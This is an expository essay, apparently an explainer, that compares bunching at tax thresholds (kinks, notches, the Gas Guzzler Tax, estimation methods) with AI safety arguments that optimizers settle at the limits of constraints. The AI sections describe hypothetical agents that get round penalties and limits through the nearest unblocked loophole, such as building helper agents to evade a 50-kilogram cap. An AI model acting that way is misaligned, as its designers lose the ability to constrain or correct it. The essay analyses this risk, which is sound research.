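# Bunching at tax and regulatory thresholds as evidence about AI systems that optimize under constraints

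## Kinks, notches and the claim that optimizers settle at limits

The Gas Guzzler Tax is a United States federal tax on new passenger cars with poor fuel economy. The manufacturer pays it once per car, and the amount depends on the car's miles-per-gallon rating in a laboratory test. The tax is $4,500 at a rating of 14.5 and $5,400 at 14.4, so losing a tenth of a mile per gallon costs the manufacturer $900 per car. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) takes this tax as its main case and finds more cars just on the lower-tax side of the tax's steps than a smooth distribution of ratings would put there.

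The tax has eleven such steps. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Gas Guzzler Tax* section, as it stood in August 2026, the tax rises from $1,000 for ratings just under 22.5 mpg to $7,700 for ratings under 12.5. A manufacturer that improves a car from 13.5 to 14.4 mpg saves no tax, but reaching 14.5 saves $900.

Economists call a pile-up beside such a step "bunching". Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, traces research on it from taxation, where it began, to social insurance, education, regulation and private prices. The method has spread partly because it needs little data. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* that anonymous counts of tax returns at each income level are enough.

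Some writers on AI safety make a similar-sounding prediction that a strong optimizer, meaning a system that searches for the option that scores highest on some measure, will settle at the limit of any constraint that holds it back. Bunching looks like a measured case of people doing this. How far it supports the prediction about AI depends on what economists and AI safety writers each claim, and they use different terms for overlapping ideas.

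### The terms

A threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which a tax or rule changes, such as 14.5 miles per gallon. At a kink, the rate on each further unit jumps but the total owed does not. If a country taxes income at 20 per cent up to $50,000 and at 40 per cent beyond, someone who earns $50,001 owes 40 cents more than someone who earns $50,000.

At a notch, the total tax or legal burden jumps when a threshold is crossed. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) gives the example of the US Saver's Credit, a tax credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 received a credit of 50 per cent on up to $2,000 of savings, while a couple with $30,001 received 20 per cent, so one more dollar of income could cost $600. Some schedules combine a notch with a kink. In 2010 one zone of Jerusalem taxed apartments of up to 120 square metres at 40.68 shekels per metre and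 larger ones at 54.70 shekels on the whole floor. The bill jumped by 1,682.40 shekels at the threshold, and each further metre was taxed at the higher rate.

The favoured side of a threshold is the side with the better treatment. For most taxes that is below the threshold, as with the Saver's Credit, but for fuel ratings it is above, so 14.5 is treated better than 14.4. Bunching means that more people, firms or products sit at or beside a threshold than would without it. It also happens outside taxation. When charities publish donors' names by size of gift, donations bunch at the low end of each bracket, where a donor gives just enough to earn the bracket's title.

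In optimization theory, a binding constraint is a limit that the optimizer would cross if it were removed. A speed limit of 65 binds a driver who would rather do 80. An interior solution is a choice strictly inside the permitted range. A driver who prefers to do 55 has one, and lifting the limit would not change her speed.

### What the AI texts claim

The AI version of the claim goes back largely to two articles on Arbital, a website where the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In one of them, *Edge instantiation*, he proposes that for most goals people could write down or teach to a machine, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an extreme edge of the space of possible solutions and looks weird to a human observer.

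Yudkowsky's first example answers Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the subject, who had suggested giving an AI the goal of making humans smile and training it on pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that the best outcome by that measure would be an astronomical number of molecule-sized smiley faces. If the available matter is M and each face uses an amount m, the number of faces is M/m, which is largest when m is the smallest amount that still counts as a smile. The size of each face therefore ends at its minimum, even though size isn't scored.

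The other example adds an explicit limit. An artificial agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace, because its goal gives more credit for more water. The designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The agent uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which build still more agents, and the workplace floods again. Capping the reward, so that four buckets of water earn the full amount and more water earns nothing extra, does not help either, because the agent can still raise the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by filling the cauldron repeatedly with many helpers.

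Yudkowsky calls the thesis a hypothesis. He claims that the problem resists simple patches, not that it has no solution, and he expects it to be much milder in weak systems than in advanced ones. The thesis rests on two premises. The first is the orthogonality thesis, the view that a system can be highly capable and still pursue almost any goal, so capability alone does not lead it to what people meant. The second is that human values are too complex for anyone to write down in full. The "edge" in the name is an edge of the whole space of options, and a numerical limit in a rulebook is only one boundary in that space, so an outcome can be extreme in Yudkowsky's sense without touching any limit that the designers set.

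Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that when designers penalize an agent's top-ranked option, its next choice may be the most similar option that escapes the penalty. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is meant to make humans happy and starts planning to give them heroin. The programmers subtract 100 units of utility whenever the AI administers heroin. As they add further penalties, the AI makes the smallest change that avoids each new one. It turns to cocaine, then to researching a drug the penalties don't cover, then to building a separate machine to administer the drug, then to paying humans to do it, and finally to an advertising campaign.

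He names three preconditions. The agent must choose by consequences, or run some other search that can land on a neighbour of the blocked option. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours. In noughts and crosses, a designer can check every square, and a ban on the centre square has no loophole. The designers must also lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess is rich too, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't have to keep adding patches.

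In the same article, Yudkowsky observes that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, the usual result is a similar practice that barely stays within the letter of the law. He takes this as evidence that the argument applies to at least some human actors, but concedes that humans obeying the law "make poor analogies for mathematical algorithms". He offers no data, and the bunching literature is a natural place to look for some.

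A commenter on the article agreed that a system which maximizes a goal minus ad hoc penalties looks doomed, and so doubted that anyone would build one. The reply was that the disagreement was about whether advanced AI systems will maximize anything over a rich space of options. If they won't, neither Arbital argument applies. Whether they will depends on how engineers build the systems, so evidence about taxpayers can't settle it.

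The third text is a remark by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in the discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on the website Edge. Russell described a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and that if people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad. Arbital gives the example of an optimizer for human safety that drives human freedom to zero.

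The mechanism is a trade-off. If giving up a little freedom adds a little safety, and the objective places no value on freedom, an optimizer gains by giving up more at every step until no freedom remains or something else intervenes. Where no trade-off exists, changing the leftover variable doesn't affect the objective, so the optimizer has no reason to move it, which is one reason Russell says "often". His "unconstrained" variables are those that neither a rule nor a term in the objective protects. His remark therefore describes what happens where there is no limit, and it needs some care if cited for the view that optimizers settle at limits.

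In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) later made explicit that the claim depends on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that it treats as fully known. He argues that a machine uncertain about human preferences would generally leave alone the features of the world whose value it does not know, and would have reason to let people switch it off.

### Three predictions

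The slogan that optimizers settle at limits covers three predictions, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

The limit prediction is that a single optimizer uses up everything a binding constraint allows. A haulier who earns by the tonne and may carry 40 tonnes sends the lorry out full. This is nearly a mathematical truth when more is always better and the optimizer controls the quantity exactly, and there is a related theorem for AI systems trained under a cap on average cost. The prediction can fail if the haulier's scales are unreliable, since the haulier may then load 39 tonnes to be safe.

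The pile-up prediction is that when many optimizers in a population face the same limit, they end up there together, and a count of them shows a spike. This requires the limit prediction to hold for some members of the population, but it need not hold for all. The members must also share the limit. If every haulier had a different permitted weight, all of them could load to the last kilogram and there would be no spike in the figures.

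The displacement prediction is that pressure blocked at the limit moves to something the rule does not measure. In one of Slemrod's examples, Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, and the market soon offered a panel truck with glass windows instead of panels and upholstered seats in the back. In another, from Indonesia, where motorcycles were treated more favourably than cars, a three-wheeled motorcycle appeared with benches for up to eight passengers. He also reports anecdotally that some people in Jerusalem buy two adjacent apartments of less than 120 square metres each and knock down the wall between them. He credits the general point to Barzel, who argued in 1976 that no tax statute can cover every dimension of a good, so buyers and sellers shift towards the untaxed ones.

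Nearest unblocked strategy and Russell's remark are mainly about displacement. Edge instantiation combines displacement with the limit prediction. In the cauldron example, the agent uses its 50 kilograms and moves the rest of the work to helpers outside the rule. None of the three texts predicts a pile-up, because each describes only one system.

Economists measure pile-ups, so the bunching literature bears most directly on the pile-up prediction. It also lends some support to the limit prediction, since a spike at 14.5 miles per gallon is hard to explain unless some carmakers stop at the first rating that earns the lower tax. The spike does not show what share of all carmakers would do so, or how close a single very capable optimizer would come to the limit. A spike gives almost no evidence about displacement. A family in Jerusalem that joins two apartments of 100 square metres has completely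 avoided the threshold, but it adds two ordinary apartments to the tax records and none to the count near 120.

### Prices, fines and hard limits

Tax thresholds also differ from some constraints on AI systems because crossing them is legal. A manufacturer may sell a car rated at 14.4 miles per gallon and pay the extra $900, and a worker may earn past a bracket boundary and pay the higher rate. A constraint on an AI system can work the same way, as a penalty the system weighs against its other rewards, or it can be a hard limit that rules some options out.

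Write x for the quantity under the rule, L for the limit and V(x) for what the optimizer gains from x before any penalty. The possibilities are then:

- Kink: the optimizer receives V(x) up to L and V(x) − t(x − L) beyond it, where t is the penalty per unit. The penalty starts at zero and grows with the distance past the limit.
- Notch: the optimizer receives V(x) up to L and V(x) − F beyond it, where F is a fixed fine for any breach, small or large.
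- Hard limit: values of x above L are not available at any price.

Suppose that each unit of x is worth 3 points. If each unit past the limit L carries a penalty of 5 points, the optimizer stops at L. If the penalty is 2 points, it continues past L, because each further unit still earns a net point. A fixed penalty of 100 points for exceeding L deters an optimizer that could go only 20 units past the limit, for a gain of 60, but not one that could go 50 units past, for a gain of 150. Once an optimizer has incurred the fixed penalty, the penalty gives it no reason to stay close to L. Only a hard limit keeps the optimizer from passing L however much it could gain.

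Yudkowsky's deduction of 100 units for administering heroin is a notch in this sense, though it applies to every breach, so the total grows with the number of breaches. The penalty in his story must be large enough to deter, because the agent always looks for a way around it and never simply accepts it. The 50-kilogram rule in the cauldron example is a hard limit.

Taxpayers who earn well past a threshold may be optimizing and have decided that the extra income is worth the tax. They are not evidence against the prediction that optimizers settle at limits, because that prediction concerns limits that an optimizer cannot exceed by accepting a penalty. Sallee and Slemrod add that estimated responses at kinks have often been weaker than theory suggests, and that the incentives at notches are frequently much stronger. The nearest human counterpart to an AI constraint with a gradually rising penalty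 is therefore a tax bracket, where responses have often been weak, while the counterpart to a heavy fixed penalty is a case like the Gas Guzzler Tax.

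## Why a maximizer stops at a threshold

Economists explain bunching with a model of one person deciding how much to earn, then ask what happens when many such people face the same tax schedule. The person values money, dislikes effort and always picks the best available combination. Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, used the model to work out how a jump in the marginal tax rate should change the distribution of incomes. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, applied it to jumps in the total tax bill, which occurred at the bracket boundaries of Pakistan's income tax. The model connects the limit prediction with the pile-up prediction because it derives a spike in the population from individual choices and shows which people stop at the threshold.

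### One person's choice

Write z for income before tax and T(z) for the tax on it. The person chooses z to make the following quantity, called utility, as large as possible:

u = z − T(z) − [n/(1 + 1/e)] × (z/n)^(1 + 1/e)

The first two terms are the money left after tax. The last term is the cost of effort in dollars. Earning ability, n, differs from person to person. The elasticity of taxable income, e, is the percentage change in reported income when the share of an extra dollar that the taxpayer keeps rises by one per cent.

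Each further dollar takes more effort to earn than the one before. By this formula, the effort cost of one more dollar is (z/n)^(1/e), or (z/n)^4 when e is 0.25. For a worker whose n is 54,000, the effort cost is about 10 cents for the 30,000th dollar, 74 cents for the 50,000th and a full dollar for the 54,000th.

The worker goes on earning as long as the next dollar costs less effort than the share of it that the tax leaves. At a constant tax rate t that share is 1 − t, so the worker stops where (z/n)^(1/e) = 1 − t. Solving for income gives

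z = n(1 − t)^e

The parameter n is the income z that a person would earn with no tax. A worker with n = 54,000 earns $51,070 under a constant tax rate of 20 per cent and $49,393 under a constant rate of 30 per cent. Raising the rate from 20 to 30 per cent reduces the share of each extra dollar the worker keeps by 12.5 per cent and income by 3.3 per cent, about a quarter as much, as an elasticity of 0.25 implies.

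The formula relies on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that a dollar is worth the same to a person whether rich or poor, so a lump-sum charge does not by itself change how much anyone works. The second is that people control their income exactly. Saez points out that partial control would produce a hump around the threshold instead of a spike at it, and Anagol and colleagues note that real bunching is usually spread out like this.

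The last assumption is that ability, n, varies smoothly across the population, with no clump at any one value. Under a single tax rate, everyone's income is n multiplied by the same number, so incomes vary smoothly too. Any spike in incomes that appears when the tax schedule gains a threshold is therefore caused by the threshold.

### A kink

Suppose the tax rate is 20 per cent up to $50,000 and 30 per cent on each dollar beyond, and e is 0.25. At $50,000, a worker with n = 54,000 values the effort of earning one more dollar at about 74 cents. The worker keeps 80 cents of each dollar up to that point, so all of them are worth earning. The worker would keep only 70 cents of the next dollar, which is less than 74, and so stops at exactly $50,000.

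The same reasoning applies to everyone for whom a dollar more at $50,000 costs between 70 and 80 cents of effort. They are the people with n between about 52,870 and 54,660. It is easier to picture them by the income they would have earned under a constant 20 per cent rate. The lowest of them would have earned $50,000 anyway, and the highest would have earned

50,000 × (0.8/0.7)^0.25 = $51,697

So everyone who would have earned between $50,000 and about $51,700 under the constant 20 per cent tax stops at $50,000. If that tax would have put one taxpayer at each dollar of income, about 1,700 taxpayers now earn exactly $50,000, while every other income still has about one. A smooth population produces a spike because people with a range of abilities all choose the same income.

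People who would have earned more than $51,697 still go past the threshold, but they earn less than they would have. Someone who would have earned $55,000 now earns about $53,200. These people move down into the range that the bunchers left, so a kink produces a spike without a gap beside it. Anagol and colleagues express the size of the spike as the number of people in the whole population who would earn $50,000 or less under the higher rate, minus the number who would do so under the lower rate.

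The strength of a kink depends on the ratio between the shares of an extra dollar that people keep above and below it. Saez gives the example of a marginal tax rate that jumps from 0 to 10 per cent, which should have the same effect as a jump from 90 to 91 per cent. In both cases, people keep nine-tenths as much of an extra dollar above the kink as below it.

A kink penalizes each unit past the threshold, but the optimizer's gain per unit is no longer constant. In the tax model, the gain from another dollar shrinks as effort increases, and sooner for some people than for others. A given kink therefore stops the people who would have gone a little past the threshold and only reduces how far the rest go past it. If the upper rate were 99 per cent instead of 30, the kink would stop everyone who would have earned up to about $149,500, and people with higher abilities would still go past the threshold.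 A rate of 100 per cent acts as a hard limit and stops everyone who would have crossed.

*Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (Goff, 2022) shows that the spike follows from convex preferences and does not depend on a particular formula for utility. Convex preferences mean, roughly, that a person who rates two combinations of money and effort equally would rather have an average of them than either one. Such a person stops at a kink exactly when they would both choose the threshold or more if the lower rate applied to all income, and choose the threshold or less if the higher rate applied to all income and a lump-sum rebate made the two tax bills equal at the threshold.

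The worker with n = 54,000 meets this test because he would earn $51,070 under one rate and $49,393 under the other. Goff also drops the assumption of convex preferences and assumes only that people's choices don't contradict each other. Under this weaker assumption, everyone who stops at the kink passes the test, but some who pass may not stop there.

### A notch

Now suppose people earning up to $50,000 pay 20 per cent tax on all their income, and people earning more pay 22 per cent on all of theirs. Goff calls this a proportional notch, and it combines a small kink with a jump in the bill. The tax on $50,000 is $10,000, and one more dollar of income raises it to just over $11,000.

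A person who earns exactly $50,000 keeps $40,000. A person who earns z above the threshold keeps 0.78z. The two amounts are equal when

0.78z = 40,000, so z = $51,282

Anyone who earns between $50,000 and $51,282 works more than they would at the threshold but takes home less. An income of $51,000, for example, leaves $39,780 after tax, compared with $40,000 at the threshold. This range is called the dominated region. Kleven and Waseem give its width as the jump in tax at the threshold divided by the share of each dollar that people keep above it, which here is $1,000/0.78 = $1,282. The argument assumes only that people want money and dislike effort, so without frictions nobody should earn an income in this region, whatever their other preferences. Real taxpayers do sometimes stay there, which the frictionless model cannot explain.

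The notch also draws people from well beyond the dominated region. Someone who could earn $55,000 would take home more than at the threshold, but the extra money might not be worth the extra effort. Kleven and Waseem define the last person who stops at $50,000 as the one who is indifferent between the threshold and the best income above it.

With e = 0.25, that person's n is about 59,970. The amounts below are in dollars, and utility is after-tax income minus the cost of effort.

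| Situation | Income before tax | Money after tax | Cost of effort | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notch, 20 per cent throughout | 56,717 | 45,374 | 9,075 | 36,299 |
| With the notch, stopping at the threshold | 50,000 | 40,000 | 4,832 | 35,168 |
| With the notch, best income above it | 56,359 | 43,960 | 8,792 | 35,168 |

The last two rows give the same utility. Anyone with less ability prefers the threshold to every income above it, and anyone with more ability earns more than the threshold. Everyone who would have earned between $50,000 and about $56,700 therefore stops at $50,000.

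Kleven and Waseem write this indifference as an equation, which they number 5. Let z* be the threshold, let Δz* be the distance from it to the income that the last buncher would have earned without the notch, and let Δt be the rise in the tax rate. Write x for z*/(z* + Δz*), the threshold as a share of that earlier income. For a proportional notch, the equation is

x − x^(1 + 1/e)/(1 + 1/e) − [1 − Δt/(1 − t)]^(1 + e)/(1 + e) = 0

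The first two terms together are the person's utility at the threshold, and the third is utility at the best income above it. Both are fractions of the money that the person would have had after tax without the notch. With t = 0.20, Δt = 0.02 and e = 0.25, the equation becomes

x − 0.2x^5 = 0.7751

The relevant solution, found numerically, is x = 0.8816, and 50,000 divided by 0.8816 is about 56,700. The equation relates the notch, the response and the elasticity, so a researcher who knows any two can work out the third. Researchers use this relationship to estimate elasticities from tax data.

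People with more ability than the last buncher earn at least $56,359, so nobody earns between $50,000 and that figure. Unlike a kink, a notch therefore produces a hole as well as a spike. With one taxpayer per dollar as before, the spike now contains about 6,700 people.

The 22 per cent rate barely reduces the earnings of people who would have earned far more. Someone who would have earned $70,000 earns about $69,600 instead. Under a pure notch, with a fixed charge of $1,000 and no change in the rate, that person would earn the full $70,000. Everyone who would have earned up to about $56,300 would still stop at the threshold, almost as many people as under the proportional notch.

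Predicting a clean hole above the threshold requires more assumptions than predicting a spike at it. Goff finds that convex preferences are not enough. The people who lower their incomes to the threshold because of the notch must also be exactly those who would otherwise have chosen incomes up to some fixed distance above it. The standard utility function guarantees this when everyone has the same elasticity, but elasticities differ in real populations.

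Kleven and Waseem work out what happens when elasticities differ between people. People with higher elasticities move to the threshold from further away. The number of people therefore rises gradually beyond the dominated region, and it reaches the level it would have had without the notch at the point from which the most responsive people moved.

### Why a small elasticity can produce a large response

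With an elasticity of 0.25, a 10 per cent cut in the share of income that people keep lowers their income by only about 2.6 per cent. Yet in the notch example, a tax increase of two percentage points leads some people to cut their income by 12 per cent, from $56,717 to $50,000. If the same increase applied only to income above $50,000, as at a kink, the last buncher would cut their income by just $317, from $50,317.

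Much of the difference comes from the marginal rate that a person at the threshold effectively faces, which rises by much more than the two points set in law. Kleven and Waseem call this the implicit marginal tax rate and calculate it as the extra tax divided by the extra income. Going from $50,000 to $52,000 adds $1,440 to the tax bill, an implicit rate of 72 per cent. Going from $50,000 to $56,717 adds $2,478, which is still 37 per cent.

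The other part of the explanation is that people lose little by moving away from their preferred income. Without the notch, the last buncher would choose $56,717, where the effort of earning one more dollar is worth about as much as the money it brings in. Earning somewhat less therefore leaves the person only slightly worse off. Cutting income from $56,717 to $50,000 reduces take-home pay by $5,374 but saves effort worth $4,243, for a net loss of $1,131. A jump of about $1,000 in the tax bill is therefore enough to make someone cut their income by thousands of dollars.

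For each threshold and elasticity, the table gives the highest income, under a constant 20 per cent rate, from which someone would still move back to $50,000.

| Elasticity | Kink, rate on extra income rises from 20 to 30 per cent | Notch, rate on all income rises from 20 to 22 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $51,282 |
| 0.1 | $50,672 | $54,300 |
| 0.25 | $51,697 | $56,717 |
| 0.5 | $53,452 | $59,670 |

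The response to the kink is nearly proportional to the elasticity. When the elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the distance from which people move back to the threshold falls to about a fifth at the kink, but only to a little less than half at the notch. With an elasticity of zero, no one responds to the kink, but people still leave the dominated region above the notch because they can have more money for less work at the threshold. Kleven and Waseem found very large responses to the Pakistani notches but small elasticities behind them. A tall spike at a notch is therefore better evidence that the jump was costly than that people respond strongly to tax rates.

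A notch can also lead people to stop working altogether, but Kleven and Waseem expect this response to be weak compared with bunching. The decision whether to work depends on the total tax bill, which a two-point rise changes only slightly. People just above the threshold have almost no reason to quit, since they can usually cut their earnings to the threshold and be nearly as well off as before.

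### When the model predicts no bunching

Even though everyone in the model optimizes perfectly, it predicts no spike at a kink if the elasticity is zero. The elasticity reflects how quickly the burden of effort rises, not how well people optimize. When that burden rises very steeply, a change in the tax rate hardly changes the best income, so nearly everyone who would have earned more than the kink amount still does. The absence of a spike therefore does not prove that people are careless or confused.

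There is also no bunching where the rate falls at the threshold. Suppose people pay 30 per cent on income up to $50,000 and 20 per cent on income beyond it. Anyone willing to earn the last dollar before the threshold for 70 cents will want to earn the next one for 80. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) shows that this produces a gap around the threshold instead of a spike. With e = 0.25, nobody would earn between about $49,150 and $50,820. People with lower ability would earn less than that, and people with higher ability would earn more, because they keep more of each dollar above the threshold.

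Saez points out that the payroll tax that funds Social Security in the United States has a threshold of this type, because its rate drops to zero above a maximum level of earnings. People can still bunch where the rate falls if the total tax bill also jumps there. Goff gives the example of the Danish tax scheme for foreigners, where both happen and people do bunch.

Direction also matters at notches. Where the tax bill falls at the threshold, the people who bunch move up from below it, which means working more. Kleven and Waseem note that nobody does this if the elasticity is zero. There is no dominated region, because everyone below the threshold at least saves effort. The guaranteed minimum of bunching at the $50,000 notch therefore exists only where tax rises.

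Finally, a threshold produces no bunching if nobody would otherwise end up just above it. A kink at $50,000 changes nothing in a trade where everyone would earn less than $45,000. If everyone would earn more than $60,000, the kink lowers everyone's income a little but doesn't produce a spike.

A notch can also keep people away from a later threshold. Suppose the tax schedule has the notch at $50,000 and a kink at $53,000, where the rate on further income rises from 22 to 25 per cent. Everyone who would have stopped at $53,000 prefers to go back to $50,000, so the kink lies inside the hole above the notch and has no spike. Bertanha and colleagues give eligibility for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, as an example of a notch large enough to hide the next tax change for some people. A researcher who looked only at the hidden kink could wrongly conclude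 that people do not respond to the change in tax rate.

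## How bunching is measured and what it can identify

Tax records show where people end up when a threshold exists, but not where they would have been without it. The excess mass depends on both, so researchers estimate the counterfactual distribution, most often by fitting a smooth curve to the counts on both sides of the threshold and interpolating between them.

### The polynomial method on invented data

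An example with a known answer shows how the method works and where it can go wrong. It uses the previous section's kink at $50,000, where the rate rises from 20 to 30 per cent. Under a constant 20 per cent rate, 2,240 taxpayers would earn within $500 of $44,000, and the number would fall by 40 with each further $1,000, to 1,760 within $500 of $56,000. With the kink, the 995 people who would have earned between $50,000 and $50,500 aim for $50,000 instead, and everyone who would have earned more earns $500 less. Some of the 995 miss the threshold by several hundred dollars, because people cannot control their incomes exactly.

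The researcher sees only the resulting incomes and proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the incomes into bins $1,000 wide and count the taxpayers in each.
2. Choose a window around the threshold that contains the whole spike, usually by looking at a graph, and set its counts aside. Here the window covers the bins at $49,000, $50,000 and $51,000.
3. Fit a polynomial to the other counts. A straight line, which is a polynomial of degree one, is enough here. Researchers often use degree seven, which can bend several times.
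4. Read off the curve's values inside the window. These are the estimated counterfactual counts.
5. Subtract them from the actual counts. The differences add up to the excess mass.

| Centre of bin | Taxpayers counted | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| $44,000 | 2,240 | 2,243 |
| $45,000 | 2,200 | 2,201 |
| $46,000 | 2,160 | 2,159 |
| $47,000 | 2,120 | 2,117 |
| $48,000 | 2,080 | 2,074 |
| $49,000 (window) | 2,240 | 2,032 |
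| $50,000 (window) | 2,635 | 1,990 |
| $51,000 (window) | 2,090 | 1,948 |
| $52,000 | 1,900 | 1,906 |
| $53,000 | 1,860 | 1,863 |
| $54,000 | 1,820 | 1,821 |
| $55,000 | 1,780 | 1,779 |
| $56,000 | 1,740 | 1,737 |

The differences in the window are 208, 645 and 142. They add up to 995, the true number of bunchers.

Most researchers then correct the fitted curve. The bunchers came from higher incomes, so the counts above the window may be too low, which would make the curve too low as well. The researcher raises all the counts above the window by the same proportion, refits the curve, and repeats this until the curve contains as many people as the data. In the example, the data contain 26,865 people and the first line only 25,870. The correction reduces the excess mass from 995 to 765.

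Forcing the totals to match makes the estimate worse. The kink lowered the income of everyone above it, so some people who would have earned just over $56,500 now earn just under it and appear in the table. The table therefore contains 865 more people than it would have without the kink, and the correction counts them as people the curve missed. The correction suits a notch with a fixed charge better, because people well above such a notch earn the same as they would have without it.

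Researchers usually compute the estimate's standard error with a bootstrap. They draw at random from the gaps between the observed counts and the fitted curve to build artificial counts, then recalculate the estimate, repeating this many times. The standard error is the standard deviation of the results. Tax records often cover a whole population, so this error mostly reflects how poorly the curve fits rather than sampling variation. It can be small even when the curve is wrong inside the window, provided the curve fits well outside it.

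The last step converts the excess mass into an elasticity. The line has a height of about 1.99 taxpayers per dollar near the threshold, so the 995 bunchers must have come from a range about $500 wide. The buncher from the top of that range would have earned $50,500 without the kink. Setting 50,000 × (0.8/0.7)^e equal to 50,500 gives e = 0.075.

Saez's formula does the same calculation but allows the density, meaning the number of taxpayers per dollar, to differ on the two sides of the threshold:

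B = (z*/2) × [h₋ + h₊/R^e] × [R^e − 1]

Here B is the excess mass, z* is the threshold, h₋ and h₊ are the densities just below and just above it, and R is the share of an extra dollar that people keep below the threshold divided by the share they keep above it. Extending the counts in the table to $50,000 from each side gives h₋ = 2.00 and h₊ = 1.98. With B = 995 and R = 0.8/0.7, the solution is again e = 0.075. With the corrected excess mass of 765, e would be about 0.058, nearly a quarter too low.

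The choice of curve matters in real data too. According to a post on Development Impact, a World Bank blog, more flexible methods should give similar estimates if the counterfactual really is a smooth polynomial. Song (2024) re-analysed the data from Saez's study with a version of the polynomial method that addresses several weaknesses in common practice, and got substantially different results from those of the usual version.

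### Matching the spike with the hole

At a notch, a researcher can measure the missing mass above the threshold as well as the excess mass at it. In the previous section's example, a fixed charge of $1,000 on incomes above $50,000 would move about 6,300 people to the threshold and leave the same number missing from the incomes just above. The researcher can fit a curve to the income distribution, leaving out both the spike and the hole, and use it to compare the excess mass with the missing mass.

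If the excess is much larger than the missing mass, the curve may be wrong, or the spike may include people who would have been there anyway. If the missing mass is much larger, some people may have left the data, for instance by stopping work.

Kleven and Waseem instead used the equality to locate the upper end of the hole. The lower end of the spike is usually easy to see on a graph, but the upper end of the hole is not, because the counts return to normal gradually. They therefore widened the window upwards until the missing mass equalled the excess mass. This is reasonable, but a researcher who imposes the equality can no longer use it as a check.

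### One spike, many elasticities

Inside the window, the researcher sees only counts that the threshold has distorted. A tall spike at a kink can therefore mean that people respond strongly to the tax rate, or that unusually many people would have earned slightly more than the threshold if there were no kink. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) show in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that data from one kink are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

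The previous section's kink illustrates the problem. About 1,697 people bunch at it when the elasticity is 0.25 and there is one taxpayer per dollar of income. The table describes that population and two others as they would look under a constant 20 per cent tax. All three have one taxpayer per dollar below $50,000.

| Elasticity | Incomes from which people move to $50,000 | Taxpayers per dollar in that range | Taxpayers per dollar above it |
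|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $50,000 to $50,672 | 2.53 | 1.02 |
| 0.25 | $50,000 to $51,697 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | $50,000 to $53,452 | 0.49 | 0.97 |

Once the kink exists, the three populations have the same income distribution, with one taxpayer per dollar below the threshold, 1,697 taxpayers at it and 1.03 per dollar above it. People in the first population barely respond to the kink, but many of them would have earned just over $50,000 without it. People in the last population respond five times as strongly, but few of them would have earned just over $50,000. No statistical method can identify which population produced the incomes from the incomes alone, and more data of the same kind would not help.

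These populations have abrupt steps, but Blomquist and colleagues prove that the result does not depend on them. For any income distribution with a spike at a kink, and any elasticity above zero, some smooth distribution of abilities produces exactly those incomes. The paper describes this as one equation with two unknowns. The number of bunchers equals the density added up across the missing range, and neither the density nor the width of that range is known.

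The polynomial method produces an estimate by assuming a shape for the density of abilities across the missing range. Blomquist and colleagues show that Saez's formula also assumes a shape, implicitly treating the density as a straight line across that range.

Defenders of the method reply that any smooth density looks straight over a short enough range, so the assumption is harmless when the kink is small. Blomquist and colleagues call this reasoning circular. The width of the range depends on both the elasticity and the size of the kink, so a researcher can't know that the range is short without knowing the elasticity.

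Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, works out what small kinks do achieve if the researcher is willing to limit how uneven the density can be. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is then roughly proportional to

√((γ + d)/(nd²)) + d^s

where n is the number of taxpayers and d, the size of the kink, is the logarithm of R. The share of people who would be at the threshold without any tax reason is γ, and s measures the smoothness of the density, with s = 1 for a density whose slope has a limit. The second term is the error from not knowing the density, and it shrinks with the kink. The first is sampling error, which grows as the kink shrinks because fewer people bunch. With γ = 0 and s = 1, a kink a quarter as large cuts the second term to a quarter but doubles the first. If a sizeable share of people would sit at the threshold anyway, perhaps because it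 is a round number, the first term nearly quadruples.

Huang also finds a problem with studying small kinks. When nobody in the sample bunches, the usual confidence interval contains only zero. A researcher would then report with certainty that people do not respond, although the sample may have been too small to include a buncher.

How much this matters in practice depends on the data. Blomquist and colleagues re-estimated the elasticity for American married couples in the 1960s, at the income where federal income tax began and the rate rose from zero to about 16 per cent. They compared estimates from Saez's formula and the polynomial method with bounds, the lowest and highest elasticities consistent with the data. To calculate the bounds, they assumed only that the density of abilities inside the window lies between its values at the two edges.

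| Window around the threshold | Saez's formula | Polynomial method | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± $1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 to 0.144 |
| ± $2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 to 0.385 |
| ± $3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 to 0.908 |
| ± $4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 to 1.516 |

The estimate from Saez's formula more than quadruples from the narrowest window to the widest. With windows of $2,000 or more, the bounds include both no response and elasticities much larger than either method's estimate. This is a difficult case because the number of taxpayers rises steeply with income around that threshold, so the densities at the two edges of a wide window differ greatly.

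### Replies to the critique

Bounds can be much narrower when the missing range is short, because even a steep density changes little over a few hundred dollars. Bertanha and colleagues limit how steeply the density can rise or fall inside that range, and a simplified version of their calculation can be applied to the invented data. The density is about two taxpayers per dollar on either side of the range. Suppose it can change by at most 0.002 for each dollar of income, which is fifty times the slope in the surrounding counts. The 995 bunchers must then have come from a range between $447 and $582 wide, so the elasticity lies between 0.067 and 0.087.

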